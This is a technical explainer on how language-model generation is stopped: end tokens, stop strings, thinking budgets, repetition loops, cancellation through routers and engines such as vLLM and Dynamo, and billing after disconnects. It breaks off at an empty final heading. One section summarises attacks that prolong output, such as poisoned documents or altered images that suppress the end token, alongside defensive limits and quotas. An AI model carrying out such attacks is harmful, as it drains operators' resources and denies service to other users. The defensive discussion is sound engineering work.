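# How to stop a language model while it is generating text

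## How a language model produces text and where it can be stopped

A large language model computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a passage, and the software around it repeats that computation until an answer is complete. Support chatbots, writing assistants and coding agents all work this way. Stopping a model means ending this repetition early or preventing it from starting. A company may want to do this because the user has left, a filter has detected harmful text, or the company no longer trusts the model. Several programs connect the user to the processor that computes the answer, and stopping one does not automatically stop the others.

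### The generation loop

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software first splits the prompt into tokens. The prompt contains the user's question and any instructions and earlier conversation the application adds. The inference engine, the software that runs the model on its processors and schedules many users' requests together, then puts all these tokens through the model in one pass, or in several if the prompt is long. This stage, called prefill, produces a probability for every token that could come next, and the engine picks one, usually with some randomness. In the next stage, called decode, the engine appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one, normally producing one token per pass.

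Gordic's *Inside vLLM* divides each step of the generation loop in vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, into three parts. First, the engine selects the requests to run. Then it runs the model and picks the tokens. Finally, it appends the tokens, converts them to readable text and checks whether any request has met a condition for ending, such as a length limit or a special end token. Because this check happens once per step, and the processor finishes any step it has begun, an engine can stop only between steps. A step can add more than one token if the engine uses speculative decoding, in which a method that needs less compute guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses in a single pass.

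Generating text does not change the model. Every step uses the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, and only the text and a store of intermediate results grow. Stopping between two steps therefore does not damage the model, and an application can later submit the unfinished text for the model to continue.

The store of intermediate results is the KV cache. It holds a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers, for every token at every layer of the model, so that the engine need not recompute the whole text for each new token. The saving typically makes generation two to three times faster, according to Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *TokenFlow*, but it costs memory. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the size per token as

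2 × L × n × d × w bytes,

where L is the number of layers, n the number of key-value pairs that each layer stores for a token, d the length of each key or value, and w the number of bytes per number. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, needs 41.9 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens by this formula, or about 327 KB a token. Designs differ a good deal. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) lists 516 KB a token for Llama-3.1 405B and only 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its keys and values. At 327 KB a token, a support conversation of 3,000 tokens occupies about 1 GB of processor memory, and it does so for as long as the engine keeps the request alive, whether or not anyone is reading the answer.

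When a request ends, vLLM returns its memory to a common pool in blocks of 16 tokens. According to *vLLM V1 Scheduling and Memory Management*, the blocks keep their contents until another request needs the space. A new request that arrives soon with the same beginning can therefore reuse some of the earlier work.

Memory matters because an engine serves many requests at once, and the number it can fit depends more on KV-cache memory than on computing power. A decode step has to read all of the model's weights to produce one token for a single request, which leaves most of the processor's arithmetic units idle, but a batch of requests can share that one reading. *GAUSS* (Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Microsoft, describes the usual method, continuous batching, in which finished requests leave the batch after each token step and waiting ones join. An engine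 can therefore drop one request between steps without stopping the others, and the freed memory can be used for a waiting request. Killing the engine process would end every answer in the batch.

### Streaming, and a bank as an example

Most chatbots use streaming, which means they send text to the user piece by piece while the model is still generating. For example, suppose a bank's support chatbot writes 50 tokens a second and human staff can take over a conversation. That speed is assumed, but it is ordinary. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran a small model on one H100 processor under light load. The first token typically came after 0.31 seconds and the last after 4.5 seconds, or roughly 70 tokens a second for answers of around 300 tokens. Chen and colleagues measured an average of 30 tokens a second on an engine under a burst of requests.

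At the bank's speed, the model writes a 300-token answer in six seconds, which is faster than people read. *DiSCo* (2025) gives a reading speed of 4 to 5 tokens a second for people aged 25 to 44, so the customer has read at most 30 tokens when the last one arrives. Chen and colleagues work with a faster reader, who notices stalling when text arrives at less than about 12 tokens a second, but even this reader would be only a quarter of the way through. A customer who presses stop on reaching an objectionable sentence will therefore often press it after the engine has finished. To keep harmful text from her, the bank needs software that checks the text as fast as the model writes it, or that holds the text back until it has been checked.

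### From the screen to the model

Suppose a customer asks her bank's chatbot why her card does not work, then closes the browser tab three seconds into the answer. By then, the inference engine has generated about 150 of the answer's 300 tokens. Whether it generates the rest depends on the layers of the system: the application, the router, the inference engine and the model.

The customer's browser tab holds an open connection to the bank's server, and closing the tab ends that connection. A stop button often does only the same thing. In the AI SDK, a toolkit for building chat pages, the stop function ends only the browser's request, as AI SDK's *Stopping Streams* explains. Text stops appearing on the screen, but the server and the model may keep running. A deliberate stop and a lost connection also look the same to the server, according to TanStack's *AbortInfo*, a reference page for another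 such toolkit.

The application, which is the bank's own program, stores the conversation, adds the bank's instructions to the customer's question and sends both on. To end the generation, developers must build the application to detect the closed connection and forward the signal. On the hosting platform Vercel, they must also enable cancellation for each server function that needs it; otherwise the generation may continue after the browser disconnects.

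Some applications deliberately keep generating after a user disconnects, so that a customer who loses her connection for a few seconds can still get the rest of the answer when she returns. For this design, AI SDK's *Abort and resumable streams* recommends a separate stop address on the server. The stop button calls that address, and the server cancels the work and clears its record of the active stream. Elsewhere, AI SDK tells developers to choose between stopping and resuming, so a team that follows only that advice may build a chatbot that resumes well but has no working stop button. The bank can also set the application to refuse any new generation, which switches off its chatbot without affecting other users of the same model.

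A router sends each request to one of several models or one of several copies of the same model. It can cancel a single request or cut off all traffic to one model. In Dynamo, NVIDIA's system for serving models across many machines, the front end monitors each client's connection. If a client disconnects, the front end signals the machine handling the request, and the cancellation passes to any linked sub-requests. The signal only sets a marker, which the engine must then check and act on. NVIDIA's *Request Cancellation Architecture* notes that the cancellation count on these machines records signals received, which may differ from the number of requests the engine ended.

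Many companies rent their model from an outside provider and cannot reach the engine directly. According to OpenRouter's *Streaming*, closing the connection of a streaming request immediately ends the computation and the billing at some of the providers to which OpenRouter passes requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. At others, including Google, Mistral and AWS Bedrock, the model runs to the end and the customer pays for the complete answer. OpenRouter's list is undated and some entries may have changed, so a company should test its own provider.

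Closing the connection cancels an ordinary OpenAI request, but OpenAI's *Background mode*, meant for tasks that take minutes, keeps a response running after the connection drops. To end it, the application must send a separate cancel call. According to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, that call works only on background responses.

When a cancellation reaches the engine, the engine removes the request from its queue or batch and frees the memory. *Scheduling in inference engines*, which walks through vLLM's code, shows that the same function ends a request when the client aborts it and when the text contains a stop string, a phrase set by the application. Zhang and Wang found that every abort they recorded reached vLLM within half a second of the client disconnecting, though up to two steps already issued to the processor still ran to completion. Their proxy, the program between the clients and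 the engine, ran on the same machine as the engine, so a system spread over several sites may well be slower. If the signal never arrives, the request keeps running with nobody waiting for it, and they call such a request orphaned. For the bank's customer, the engine would waste work on 25 more tokens during a half-second delay, or on all 150 if the request were orphaned.

The model is a large file of numbers with no stop control. It helps end an answer only by giving the end token a high probability when the text is complete. The loop produces a model refusal, a reply that declines the request in ordinary text, the same way it produces any other answer. To stop the model itself, operators must unload it from the processors or have the router stop sending it requests. Every application that uses the model then loses access to it, but the applications and the router keep running and can switch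 to another model.

### Five properties of a stop

A stop can be described by what triggers it, who or what makes the decision, how many requests it covers, how long it lasts, and whether the work can resume. The trigger and the decision can be separate. For example, when a customer closes her browser tab, the trigger is the broken connection, but the application's code determines whether to treat it as a request to stop.

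Stopping the model takes the combined time needed to notice the trigger, decide, pass on the signal and finish the steps in progress. At 50 tokens a second, the model can generate up to 50t more tokens during a stop that takes t seconds. If a supervisor needs ten seconds to react, the model could generate 500 more tokens, which is more than the whole answer contains.

A client that reconnects to an OpenAI background response can resume the stream where it left off, because the generation never stopped. If the generation was cancelled, the application must send a new request, and the engine processes the prompt again except for the parts still in its cache. vLLM also pauses requests on its own when KV-cache memory runs out. It takes a request out of the batch, by default the most recent arrival, frees its memory and later recomputes what was lost, so the user notices at most a delay.

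The table applies the five properties to the main kinds of stop. A classifier block is a stop imposed by a guard model or a probe. A guard model is a separate classifier that judges prompts or responses, and a probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. A routing circuit breaker is a rule that makes the router stop sending requests to a failing model and later test whether the model has recovered.

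| Kind of stop | Trigger | Who or what decides | Requests covered | Time | Can the work resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule in the loop | End token, stop string or length limit | The engine, under the request's settings | One | The current step, about 20 milliseconds at the bank | Yes, in a new request that contains the text so far |
| Cancellation | Stop button, closed connection or timeout | The user or the application | One, with any linked sub-requests | Signal within half a second in the tests of Zhang and Wang; no stop at all if a layer drops it | Only as a new request |
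| Classifier block | A guard model or probe rates the text as harmful | The classifier, at a threshold that the operator sets | Usually one | Depends on how often the classifier checks | Not as the same answer; the application may try another model |
| Model out of service | Repeated errors or a fault in the model | A routing circuit breaker or an operator | All requests to that model | New requests: once the router applies the change; running ones may finish first | Yes, when the model returns |
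| Feature switched off | A security problem or other incident | The company's staff | Every conversation in the feature | Includes the time people need to decide | Yes, when staff switch it on again; human staff can take over meanwhile |

Taking a model out of service or switching off a feature may not stop requests that are already running. If the bank's staff disable the chatbot while forty customers are receiving answers, those answers may continue unless the application also cancels each one. Each cancellation has to pass through the same layers as the signal from the closed browser tab.

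## Stopping rules inside the generation loop

In outline, the test that the inference engine runs after each step of the generation loop looks like this:

```
after each new token:
    if the answer is shorter than the minimum length:
        continue
    if the token is the end token:
        stop (finished)
    if the answer has reached the output limit,
       or the prompt and answer fill the context window:
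        stop (too long)
    if the answer's text contains a stop string:
        cut the text at the stop string
        stop (stop string found)
    continue
```

The context window is the longest text a model can process at once, including the prompt. The minimum length is optional. vLLM follows nearly this order, except that a separate process searches for stop strings, because it needs readable text. Hugging Face's Transformers library can also stop after a set time, according to a guide by Forgather.

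### The end token and the output limit

The end token, in full the end-of-sequence token, is an entry in the model's vocabulary that stands for no text. Developers put it at the end of the answers they train the model on, which teaches the model when to make it likely. Even then, the engine may pick another token. If hᵢ is the probability of the end token at position i, the probability that an answer is still running after N tokens is

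(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_N).

In a normal answer, h, the probability of stopping at each token, is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and high after the last sentence. If h stayed at 0.001 throughout, 37% of answers would still be running after 1,000 tokens.

Sampling settings can remove the end token from the candidates. Many services use top-p sampling, which keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it takes to reach a set total probability, such as 90%. If one token has a probability of 92%, it becomes the only candidate, and an end token with 5% cannot be chosen at that position.

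The end token can also come too early. An older guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes empty replies of two or three tokens, which typically occur when an application adds text immediately after a tool's result. Sending the empty reply back does not help, so the application has to add a new user message asking the model to continue.

The engine counts tokens and stops at the output limit the application has set, regardless of token probabilities and even in the middle of a sentence. A bank's chatbot might write "You can withdraw the money without a penalty" and reach the limit before adding "after 1 January". If the limit falls inside a tool call, which is a structured command for other software, the application receives a command with no closing bracket. The application should therefore check the stop reason before it shows the text as complete or runs the command.

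A token limit cuts off the answer but does not make the model write more briefly. For shorter answers, OpenAI's help page on response length recommends stating the desired length in the prompt. Some applications automatically ask the model to continue when an answer is cut off, which weakens the limit. A sample program in Anthropic's guide makes up to three requests of 4,096 tokens each, so the total limit is 12,288 tokens.

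### Stop strings split across tokens

Providers also call a stop string a stop sequence. One of OpenAI's examples is "6.", which ends a numbered list after five items. A plain text search for "6." would also cut off an answer that mentions a 6.5% interest rate, so the bank needs a string that ordinary answers do not contain.

The characters of a stop string may arrive as one token or several, so the engine can't detect it by waiting for one particular token. vLLM therefore converts the new tokens to text and searches that, along with enough of the earlier text to catch a match that began there. A streaming server must also avoid sending the start of a stop string before the rest has been generated. To prevent this, vLLM always holds back the last n − 1 characters of the text generated so far, where n is the length of the longest stop string.

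Suppose the bank stores conversations as a script in which every message from the customer begins with "Customer:". A model that has finished its answer may go on to write the customer's next message, so the bank makes "Customer:" a stop string. It has nine characters, and vLLM holds back eight. Here the model produces the string as three tokens:

| Token just added | Text sent so far | Text held back |
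|---|---|---|
| `expired.` | `Your card has ` | `expired.` |
| ` Cust` | `Your card has expir` | `ed. Cust` |
| `omer` | `Your card has expired. ` | `Customer` |
| `:` | `Your card has expired. ` | none, because the string is complete |

When the colon arrives, the server finds the whole string, cuts the text off just before it and ends the request. The customer sees no part of the label. If the last token had been "s" instead of the colon, the server would have sent the "C" and continued generating.

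Eight characters are about two tokens of English, so the customer reads the answer about 40 milliseconds late. A stop string of 200 characters would delay it by about a second. The engine may also compute another token before the match stops it, but the customer never receives that token.

The engine from PaddlePaddle, a Chinese machine-learning platform, compares sequences of tokens instead. This can miss a stop string if the model generates the same characters as different tokens.

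### Limits on hidden thinking

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called thinking or reasoning, before its answer. Users often see only a summary of these steps or nothing, but the engine generates their tokens in the same loop as the answer, and the provider bills for them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens per response.

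OpenAI's output limit covers both thinking and the answer, so a request can reach the limit, and cost money, before the model has written a visible word. OpenAI recommends that developers new to these models reserve at least 25,000 tokens, which would take more than eight minutes to generate at the bank's 50 tokens a second. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) uses "overflow" for runs that reach a limit of 32,000 tokens while the model is still thinking. These runs produce no answer, and the researchers did not try to recover code from the unfinished reasoning.

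Not all of the thinking settings that providers offer are limits. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, developers could give earlier Claude models a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens or more, but the budget was "a target rather than a strict cap". Claude 4.7 and later models, including Claude Opus 5.5, reject a request that sets a thinking budget. The current controls, described in Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, are an effort level that guides how much the model thinks and a hard limit on thinking and answer combined. When the model uses tools, one turn of the conversation can take many requests, each with its own limit. Ten requests limited to 4,096 tokens each could use 40,960 in total, so an application has to count tokens across requests to limit the whole turn.

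NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* offers both a strict limit on thinking tokens and a low-effort setting that only encourages shorter reasoning. A company that runs its own engine can also enforce a strict limit. vLLM counts the tokens after the marker that opens the thinking. When the budget runs out, it raises the score of the closing marker so far that the model can't choose any other token. The model then moves on to the answer, so the user gets a reply, though it is based on unfinished reasoning. If the model keeps reasoning in the answer, only the output limit applies.

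This enforcement has failed in practice. A user's report on vLLM's forum, *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0*, says that on some pages of a document the model wrote its reasoning as plain text and never reached the structured output. The user suspected that the engine had ignored the budget. The model had also left out the opening marker, and the current version of the rule would not start counting unless that marker appeared in the prompt or the output. According to Neoteric's *Your vLLM thinking budget was doing nothing with MTP on*, a blog post about vLLM's release notes, budgets also had no effect under speculative decoding until version 0.21.0 in May 2026. Operators can check their own systems by setting a very small budget and counting the thinking tokens returned.

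### Repetition loops

Sometimes a model writes the same line again and again until it reaches the output limit. Each copy becomes part of the text the model reads before choosing the next token, which makes another copy more likely. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, studied why models stay in such loops. They gave eleven open models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) passages repeated up to 200 times and calculated the probability of another copy.

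Under top-p sampling at 90%, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, ended up locked, meaning that every token of the next copy was the only candidate and the end token could not appear. Without top-p, none locked. A loop can still last a long time without locking. If a loop is 20 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.999, the model completes another copy with probability 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. On average it writes about 50 more copies, or 1,000 tokens.

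Chen and Wang also let models write freely, with a limit of 3,000 tokens and the settings the models' developers recommend. When prompts asked for structured text such as tables, lists and JSON, a common data format, Qwen3-4B looped until the limit in 59 of 360 answers and Llama-3.1-8B in 54. When prompts asked for ordinary prose, Qwen never looped and Llama looped in 7% of answers. With top-p turned off and the same temperature, a setting for how random the choice is, Qwen still looped until the limit in 53 structured answers and Llama in 40. More randomness reduced these counts to 24 and 0, but Llama then delivered at least 90% of the requested items in 23% of its answers, down from 53%.

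Another remedy is to lower the score of tokens that would continue a repetition. DRY, a widely used penalty, grows with the length of the repeated passage. To protect formatting, it restarts its measurement at line breaks, colons and quotation marks. These are frequent in JSON and tables, so the penalty stays small where loops are common. With DRY, 31 loops still ran to the limit for Qwen and 32 for Llama. Chen and Wang added a penalty that grows with the number of copies, and both figures fell to zero.

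Some text ought to repeat, and these penalties can suppress it. When a user asked for verbatim repetition, DRY cut the success rate from above 90% to about 10%, with or without the new penalty added. DRY also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations reuse the same expressions. The new penalty on its own kept the default accuracy, and only one of 1,800 structured answers across five models was still looping at the limit. It is therefore the better choice for a model that has to calculate, although it also makes exact copying less reliable.

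Reasoning models have more room to loop because their token limits are higher. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) gave reasoning models 30,000 tokens each and found loops in all of them, with fewer in the larger models of each family. Many loops start when the model is stuck. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes models that repeat the same steps because they have found no solution but do not end the answer. These experiments used open models, many of them small, so the looping rates may not apply to the largest commercial models.

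An engine can also detect loops directly. vLLM has an optional rule that ends a request when a pattern of tokens has repeated a set number of times. Requiring fewer repeats saves more tokens but causes more false stops. If a single token repeated three times is enough, a row of dashes could end an answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* counts loops with a detector that requires at least three full copies and 2,000 characters. PaddlePaddle's engine uses probability instead. By default, it stops after more than 3,000 consecutive tokens that were each almost certain. At the bank, generating that many tokens would take a minute, and a chatbot with an output limit of 3,000 tokens would never trigger the rule.

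### Attacks that prolong generation

An attacker can cause runaway output to raise a company's costs or slow its service for other users. *Chatter Attack* (2026) names malicious users and business competitors as possible attackers. The person who sends the request may also be innocent, because the harmful input can be in a document or code repository that the model reads. Most of these attacks keep the probability of the end token low. Some require access to the model's weights, but the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) also lists attacks that work through an ordinary API.

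*LingoLoop Attack* (2025) tested altered images on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model that reads both images and text. The attack delays the end token and pushes the model towards repetition. The repetition part alone produced about 562 tokens on average, whereas the full attack made the model reach its maximum output length. According to *BenchOverflow* (2026), the reported increase was up to 30 times the normal number of tokens, with energy use rising in proportion. A 30-fold increase would turn each of the bank's 300-token answers into 9,000 tokens, which would take three minutes to generate and occupy about 3 GB of KV cache at 327 KB a token. The result comes from one small model, so it is better evidence that the attack is possible than of how much it would burden a large service.

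*BenchOverflow* studies plain prompts that contain no attack but still lead to very long answers. A filter that looks for strange input would let these prompts through, so a service needs limits that work whatever the prompt contains.

The output limit is the simplest of these. If the bank sets it at 600 tokens, no request can generate more than twice the length of the usual answer, however clever the attack. A reasoning model needs a much higher limit. At 25,000 tokens, one request can generate 83 times the length of the usual answer, and the engine cannot easily distinguish wasted thinking from work on a hard problem. The limit also protects the company more than the user, because a customer whose uploaded document contains an attack still gets a cut-off answer or none.

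An attacker can also send many requests, which per-user quotas help to limit. Anthropic's API, for example, rejects requests with an error once a customer exceeds its rate limit. The bank should count tokens, including those used for hidden thinking, because a quota on requests would treat short and long answers alike. Twenty requests use 6,000 output tokens if the answers are normal, but 500,000 if each runs to a limit of 25,000.

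A daily token quota does not prevent a user from running ten long requests at once. At 25,000 tokens each, they would need about 82 GB of KV cache, roughly the entire memory of an H100 processor. When memory runs out, vLLM evicts requests. *Scheduling in inference engines* gives a small example in which eight requests start together and only the oldest can finish. A cap on simultaneous requests per user prevents one account from filling the memory.

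Quotas work less well against an attacker with many accounts, or on a public chat page where customers do not log in. If the attack comes through a poisoned document, it uses up the victim's quota, and the victim may lose access for the rest of the day. A quota that the service checks only when a request arrives does not stop requests already running.

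## Cancelling a request that is already running

To cancel a running request, software outside the generation loop has to signal the loop to stop. In connection-based cancellation, the client closes its connection, and the server treats the closure as an instruction to stop. In explicit cancellation, the client sends a separate message that names the request to end. Many systems combine the two, with the browser closing a connection and a router further along turning the closure into an explicit message.

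### From the stop button to the scheduler

Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot to compare its mortgages. The full answer would be 2,000 tokens long and take 40 seconds. She presses stop after four seconds, when the engine has generated 200 tokens. If the bank runs vLLM behind NVIDIA's Dynamo, the signal takes this path:

1. The browser closes its connection to the bank's application.
2. The application detects the closure and closes its own connection to Dynamo's front end.
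3. The front end cancels the request's context, a record that holds the request's identifier and state, and sends a control message to the machine running the model.
4. That machine marks its copy of the context as stopped. The code that connects Dynamo to vLLM checks the mark and aborts the request in vLLM.
5. vLLM takes the request out of its queue, and the scheduler, the part of the engine that picks the requests for each step, leaves it out of the next one.
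6. vLLM returns the request's KV-cache blocks to the pool of free memory.

At the second step, the application can also save the unfinished answer. AI SDK lets developers run their own code when a request is aborted, for example to write the partial text to a database. If the customer continues the conversation later, the chatbot has a record of what it already told her.

As a backup to the control message in the third step, the machine running the model treats a dropped connection from the front end as a cancellation, according to NVIDIA. If the front end crashes, the machines behind it therefore still receive a signal to stop.

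Dynamo can either stop or kill a request. A stop signals the engine to produce no more results, but those already in the stream remain valid. A kill also signals it to discard any results still waiting in the stream, though some engines may not support this. The difference hardly matters if the customer has closed the browser tab, but a program that will use the partial answer should stop the request rather than kill it.

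A bank that runs vLLM without Dynamo relies on vLLM's own web server to detect when a client disconnects. For a request that is not streaming, the server starts two tasks, one that produces the answer and one that waits for the client to disconnect. When either task finishes, the server cancels the other. For a streaming answer, the object that sends the text watches for the disconnect instead. The developers avoided the web framework's built-in disconnect check because it does not work with middleware, extra code that handles incoming requests, for example to log them.

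vLLM's scheduler has a function that ends requests. It accepts one request identifier, a list of them, or none, in which case it ends every request. At the next step, the scheduler sends the part of the engine that runs the model a list of the requests that have just finished, so that it can clear its stored data about them. At the bank, a decode step takes about 20 milliseconds, so this cleanup adds almost no delay. A prefill step can take much longer because it may process a whole prompt at once, and an abort that arrives during the step has to wait for it to end.

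### What a late signal costs

The number of wasted tokens is the generation speed times the delay before the cancellation signal reaches the engine. At 50 tokens a second, a 0.2-second delay wastes 10 tokens. If one layer fails to forward the signal, the engine generates all 1,800 remaining tokens of the mortgage answer, which takes another 36 seconds.

The abandoned request also keeps its memory during that time. At 327 KB a token, a conversation that was 3,000 tokens long before the answer began occupies about 1 GB of KV cache when the customer presses stop and 1.6 GB when the answer ends. In a busy engine, this memory is usually a larger loss than the computation, because a waiting request could have used it, while removing one request from a full batch barely shortens each step.

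Lost cancellation signals do the most harm when a service is already overloaded. Responses slow down, clients time out and disconnect, and the engine keeps working on their requests. If each client then retries once, the engine has two requests per client and slows down further. njhill (2024), a member of the vLLM project, pointed to this compounding effect in a list of faults in vLLM's handling of disconnected clients.

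The list, from August 2024, shows that cancellation was incomplete in vLLM, a widely used engine. Streaming chat requests had no abort logic and kept running after the client disconnected. When a cancelled request contained several prompts, vLLM aborted only one of the running sequences. If a request was cancelled while still in the queue, vLLM processed its prompt before aborting it, which wasted time when the engine was overloaded. The list also includes a suspected fault in memory cleanup when the server shut down.

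The release notes for vLLM 0.5.5, *What's Changed*, include njhill's overhaul of request cancellation. The current code checks for disconnects during streaming, and one call to the scheduler can end several requests. According to a thread on vLLM's forum, *How is vLLM handling internal queue requests?*, vLLM now finds a cancelled request in the queue by its identifier and removes it before execution. The thread's answers come from an automated assistant, so an operator should test this on the installed version. With these changes, the faults mainly concern companies that still run an old release.

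### Layers that do not forward the signal

Even an up-to-date engine can stop a request only if the cancellation signal reaches it. In Dynamo, the function that handles a request on each machine takes the context as an optional argument, and if the developer leaves it out, the function has no context to check for cancellation. The developer must also pass the context along when the function sends a further request to another machine. Otherwise Dynamo does not link the two requests, and cancelling the first leaves the second running. An agent's tool calls, which may run on systems outside Dynamo, need their own means of cancellation.

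How quickly a cancelled request stops depends on how often the code checks for cancellation. An example in NVIDIA's guide runs a loop of 1,000 pieces of work and checks the context before each one. If a piece takes two seconds, the loop can keep running for up to two seconds after the request is cancelled.

Some connections between a router and an engine do not pass on a closure. docs.rs' *smg-grpc-client 1.6.0* documents a library that connects routers to vLLM and several other engines. When the router abandons a stream early, the library sends an explicit abort message because the engine cannot otherwise detect that it should stop. If the message fails, the library logs a warning and does not retry, so the request keeps running until it meets one of its own stopping conditions.

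Operators can look for such gaps by comparing counters. Dynamo counts cancellations at the front end and again on the machines that run the model. NVIDIA's *Request Cancellation*, an earlier version of the guide, explains that a machine counts each cancelled request once, even if it detects both a control message and a closed connection. In the guide's sample output, both totals are eight. Matching totals suggest that the signals crossed the network, but the engine may still have ignored them. A more direct test is to start one long answer on an otherwise idle engine, press stop, and check that the number of running requests, which vLLM's scheduler reports, falls to zero.

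### Aborts that arrive too late

A customer may press stop just as the engine generates the last token. By the time the abort arrives, the request is no longer in the queue, so vLLM's scheduler correctly does nothing. The router library avoids sending such aborts by marking each stream that ends normally as completed.

Other race conditions between finishing and aborting a request can leave the parts of an engine with different records. One bug report in vLLM's code repository describes an interval when the front end has deleted its record of a request but has not yet sent the abort to the engine, so the engine is still working on a request that the front end cannot look up. The interval is normally very short, so the developers inserted a 13-second pause to reproduce the problem. Their fix treats aborted and completed requests separately and makes the front end keep its record for at least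 as long as the engine does.

In systems that split prefill and decode between machines, aborting a finished request can cause problems, because an engine can finish its share of the work and still hold memory for another machine.

### When one machine reads the prompt and another writes the answer

Large services often run prefill and decode on separate machines. The prefill machine reads the prompt and builds the KV cache. The decode machine then copies the cache and writes the answer. The prefill machine has to keep the cache in memory until the copy is complete.

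If the decode machine crashes or disconnects, it never collects the cache. In vLLM's original design, the prefill machine waited a fixed time, 480 seconds by default, before freeing the memory. According to vLLM's *NIXL KV Cache Lease Renewal*, this could tie up several gigabytes for up to eight minutes, leaving less room for new requests. Ten of the bank's 3,000-token conversations would occupy about 10 GB.

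A shorter fixed time would have caused a different problem. During a surge of traffic, a request can wait a long time in the decode machine's queue. If the prefill machine frees the cache too early, it has to process the whole prompt again, which adds work to a system that is already overloaded.

vLLM now uses a lease, which is a claim on memory that expires unless the decode machine renews it. The first lease lasts 30 seconds. As soon as a request enters its queue, the decode machine begins to send a short message, called a heartbeat, about every five seconds. Each heartbeat moves the expiry to 20 seconds after its arrival, unless the existing expiry is later. A busy decode machine can therefore keep the cache for as long as it needs, while a crashed one stops sending heartbeats and loses its claim. The table follows one request whose decode machine crashes after 22 seconds:

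| Seconds after prefill ends | Event | Lease expires at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prefill machine grants the lease | 30 seconds |
| 5 | Heartbeat | 30 seconds |
| 10 | Heartbeat | 30 seconds |
| 15 | Heartbeat | 35 seconds |
| 20 | Heartbeat | 40 seconds |
| 22 | Decode machine crashes | 40 seconds |
| 40 | Prefill machine frees the memory | – |

The memory is held without being used for 18 seconds here, whereas the old design would have held it for another 458. These times are approximate because the machines send and process heartbeats between passes through the model, so a long pass delays them. With the default settings, a heartbeat can be several seconds late without the lease expiring.

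The decode machine also stops renewing the lease when a customer cancels her request. If she cancels before the copy has begun, the prefill machine holds her cache until the lease runs out. An abort could free it sooner, but an earlier change to vLLM made the engine ignore aborts for finished requests and leave the cleanup to the timeout. A follow-up proposal in vLLM's repository would free the memory as soon as the abort arrives, which matters most when many machines are short of memory.

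One 480-second timeout remains, for multi-turn conversations in which the decode machine keeps its own cache so that the prefill machine can reuse it for the customer's next message. Heartbeats would not help, because no machine can predict whether or when the customer will write again. If the customer never does, the cache may sit unused for eight minutes.

When prefill runs on a separate machine, whether a user can cancel during prefill depends on the engine. NVIDIA's feature list for Dynamo excludes this for SGLang, another open-source engine. NVIDIA lists cancellation as working in its own engine, TensorRT-LLM, during both prefill and decode, on one machine or several. With SGLang, the system may still read all of a long document even if the customer presses stop immediately after uploading it.

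### Who pays after a disconnect

A company that rents its model pays by the token, so it also pays for tokens generated after a lost cancellation. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, the 1,800 unwanted tokens of the mortgage answer cost 1.8 cents. If 10,000 customers a day stop an answer of that length at the same point and their cancellations are lost, the bank pays $180 a day for the unwanted tokens.

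OpenRouter lists 24 providers that support cancellation, including Microsoft's Azure, and 24 that do not, including AWS Bedrock. Moving an application between Azure and Bedrock can therefore change the cost of every stopped answer.

Even at the providers in the first group, cancellation through OpenRouter works only for streaming requests. If an application requests the whole answer at once and then disconnects, the model still finishes the answer and the customer pays for all of it. vLLM's own server also cancels non-streaming requests, so this limit does not apply to inference engines in general. A company that wants its stop button to save money through OpenRouter therefore needs to use streaming, even if it does not show the text as it arrives.

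Cancelling a stream makes the bill harder to check. OpenRouter's chat interface sends the number of tokens used in an extra message at the end of the stream, so a client that disconnects early never receives it. The application can count the tokens it has received, but this count leaves out any that the model generated after the disconnect. To find those, the application can save the generation identifier that OpenRouter returns with each response and compare its own count with the provider's usage records.

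Ably, a company that sells messaging services for live applications, cites a team that paid for about 13,000 tokens after a user aborted a request, because the server did not treat the closed connection as a deliberate stop. The account is second-hand, and Ably sells an alternative. At the assumed price the loss was only 13 cents, but it would recur with every such abort. Billing rules may differ when a provider's own classifier ends the answer.

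Connections can also close by accident, which might cancel a request the customer is still waiting for. Some networks cut a connection if it carries no data for a while, and a reasoning model may send nothing while it is thinking. To prevent such timeouts, OpenRouter occasionally sends a short comment, which the application can ignore or use to show a loading indicator.

### Explicit cancel calls

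A task in OpenAI's background mode keeps running if the connection drops, so the application has to send a cancel call to stop it. The application receives an identifier when it starts the task, and uses that identifier to check the status every few seconds and to cancel.

According to OpenAI, repeating a cancel call does no harm and returns the final response. So if an application on an unreliable network gets no reply to its first call, it can send another without checking whether the first one arrived.

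An application needs a background task's identifier to cancel it. When the task also streams its text, the identifier arrives in the first message of the stream. If the connection fails before that, the application cannot cancel the running task. One of OpenAI's sample programs raises an error in this case. The application should save the identifier as soon as it arrives, in a place that will survive a crash.

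A task marked "cancelled" may still be running. In a post on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Jha (2025) described a test with GPT-4.1 and a prompt meant to produce 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. Jha cancelled the task within a second, and its status changed to "cancelled". A few minutes later the status was "completed" and the full response was available. At 50 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens take more than three minutes, so the timing would fit a task that had kept running. This is one user's report from July 2025, and the fault may no longer exist. An application can guard against it by keeping its own record of the user's stop and discarding any answer that arrives afterwards.

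A busy chatbot runs on several copies of the same server, and only one holds the stream for a given answer. Ably points out that an explicit stop call, sent as a separate request, may reach a different copy, which has no stream to abort. The bank can prevent this by storing which copy handles each answer, or by writing the stop to a shared database that every copy checks while streaming.

### Interrupting a voice assistant

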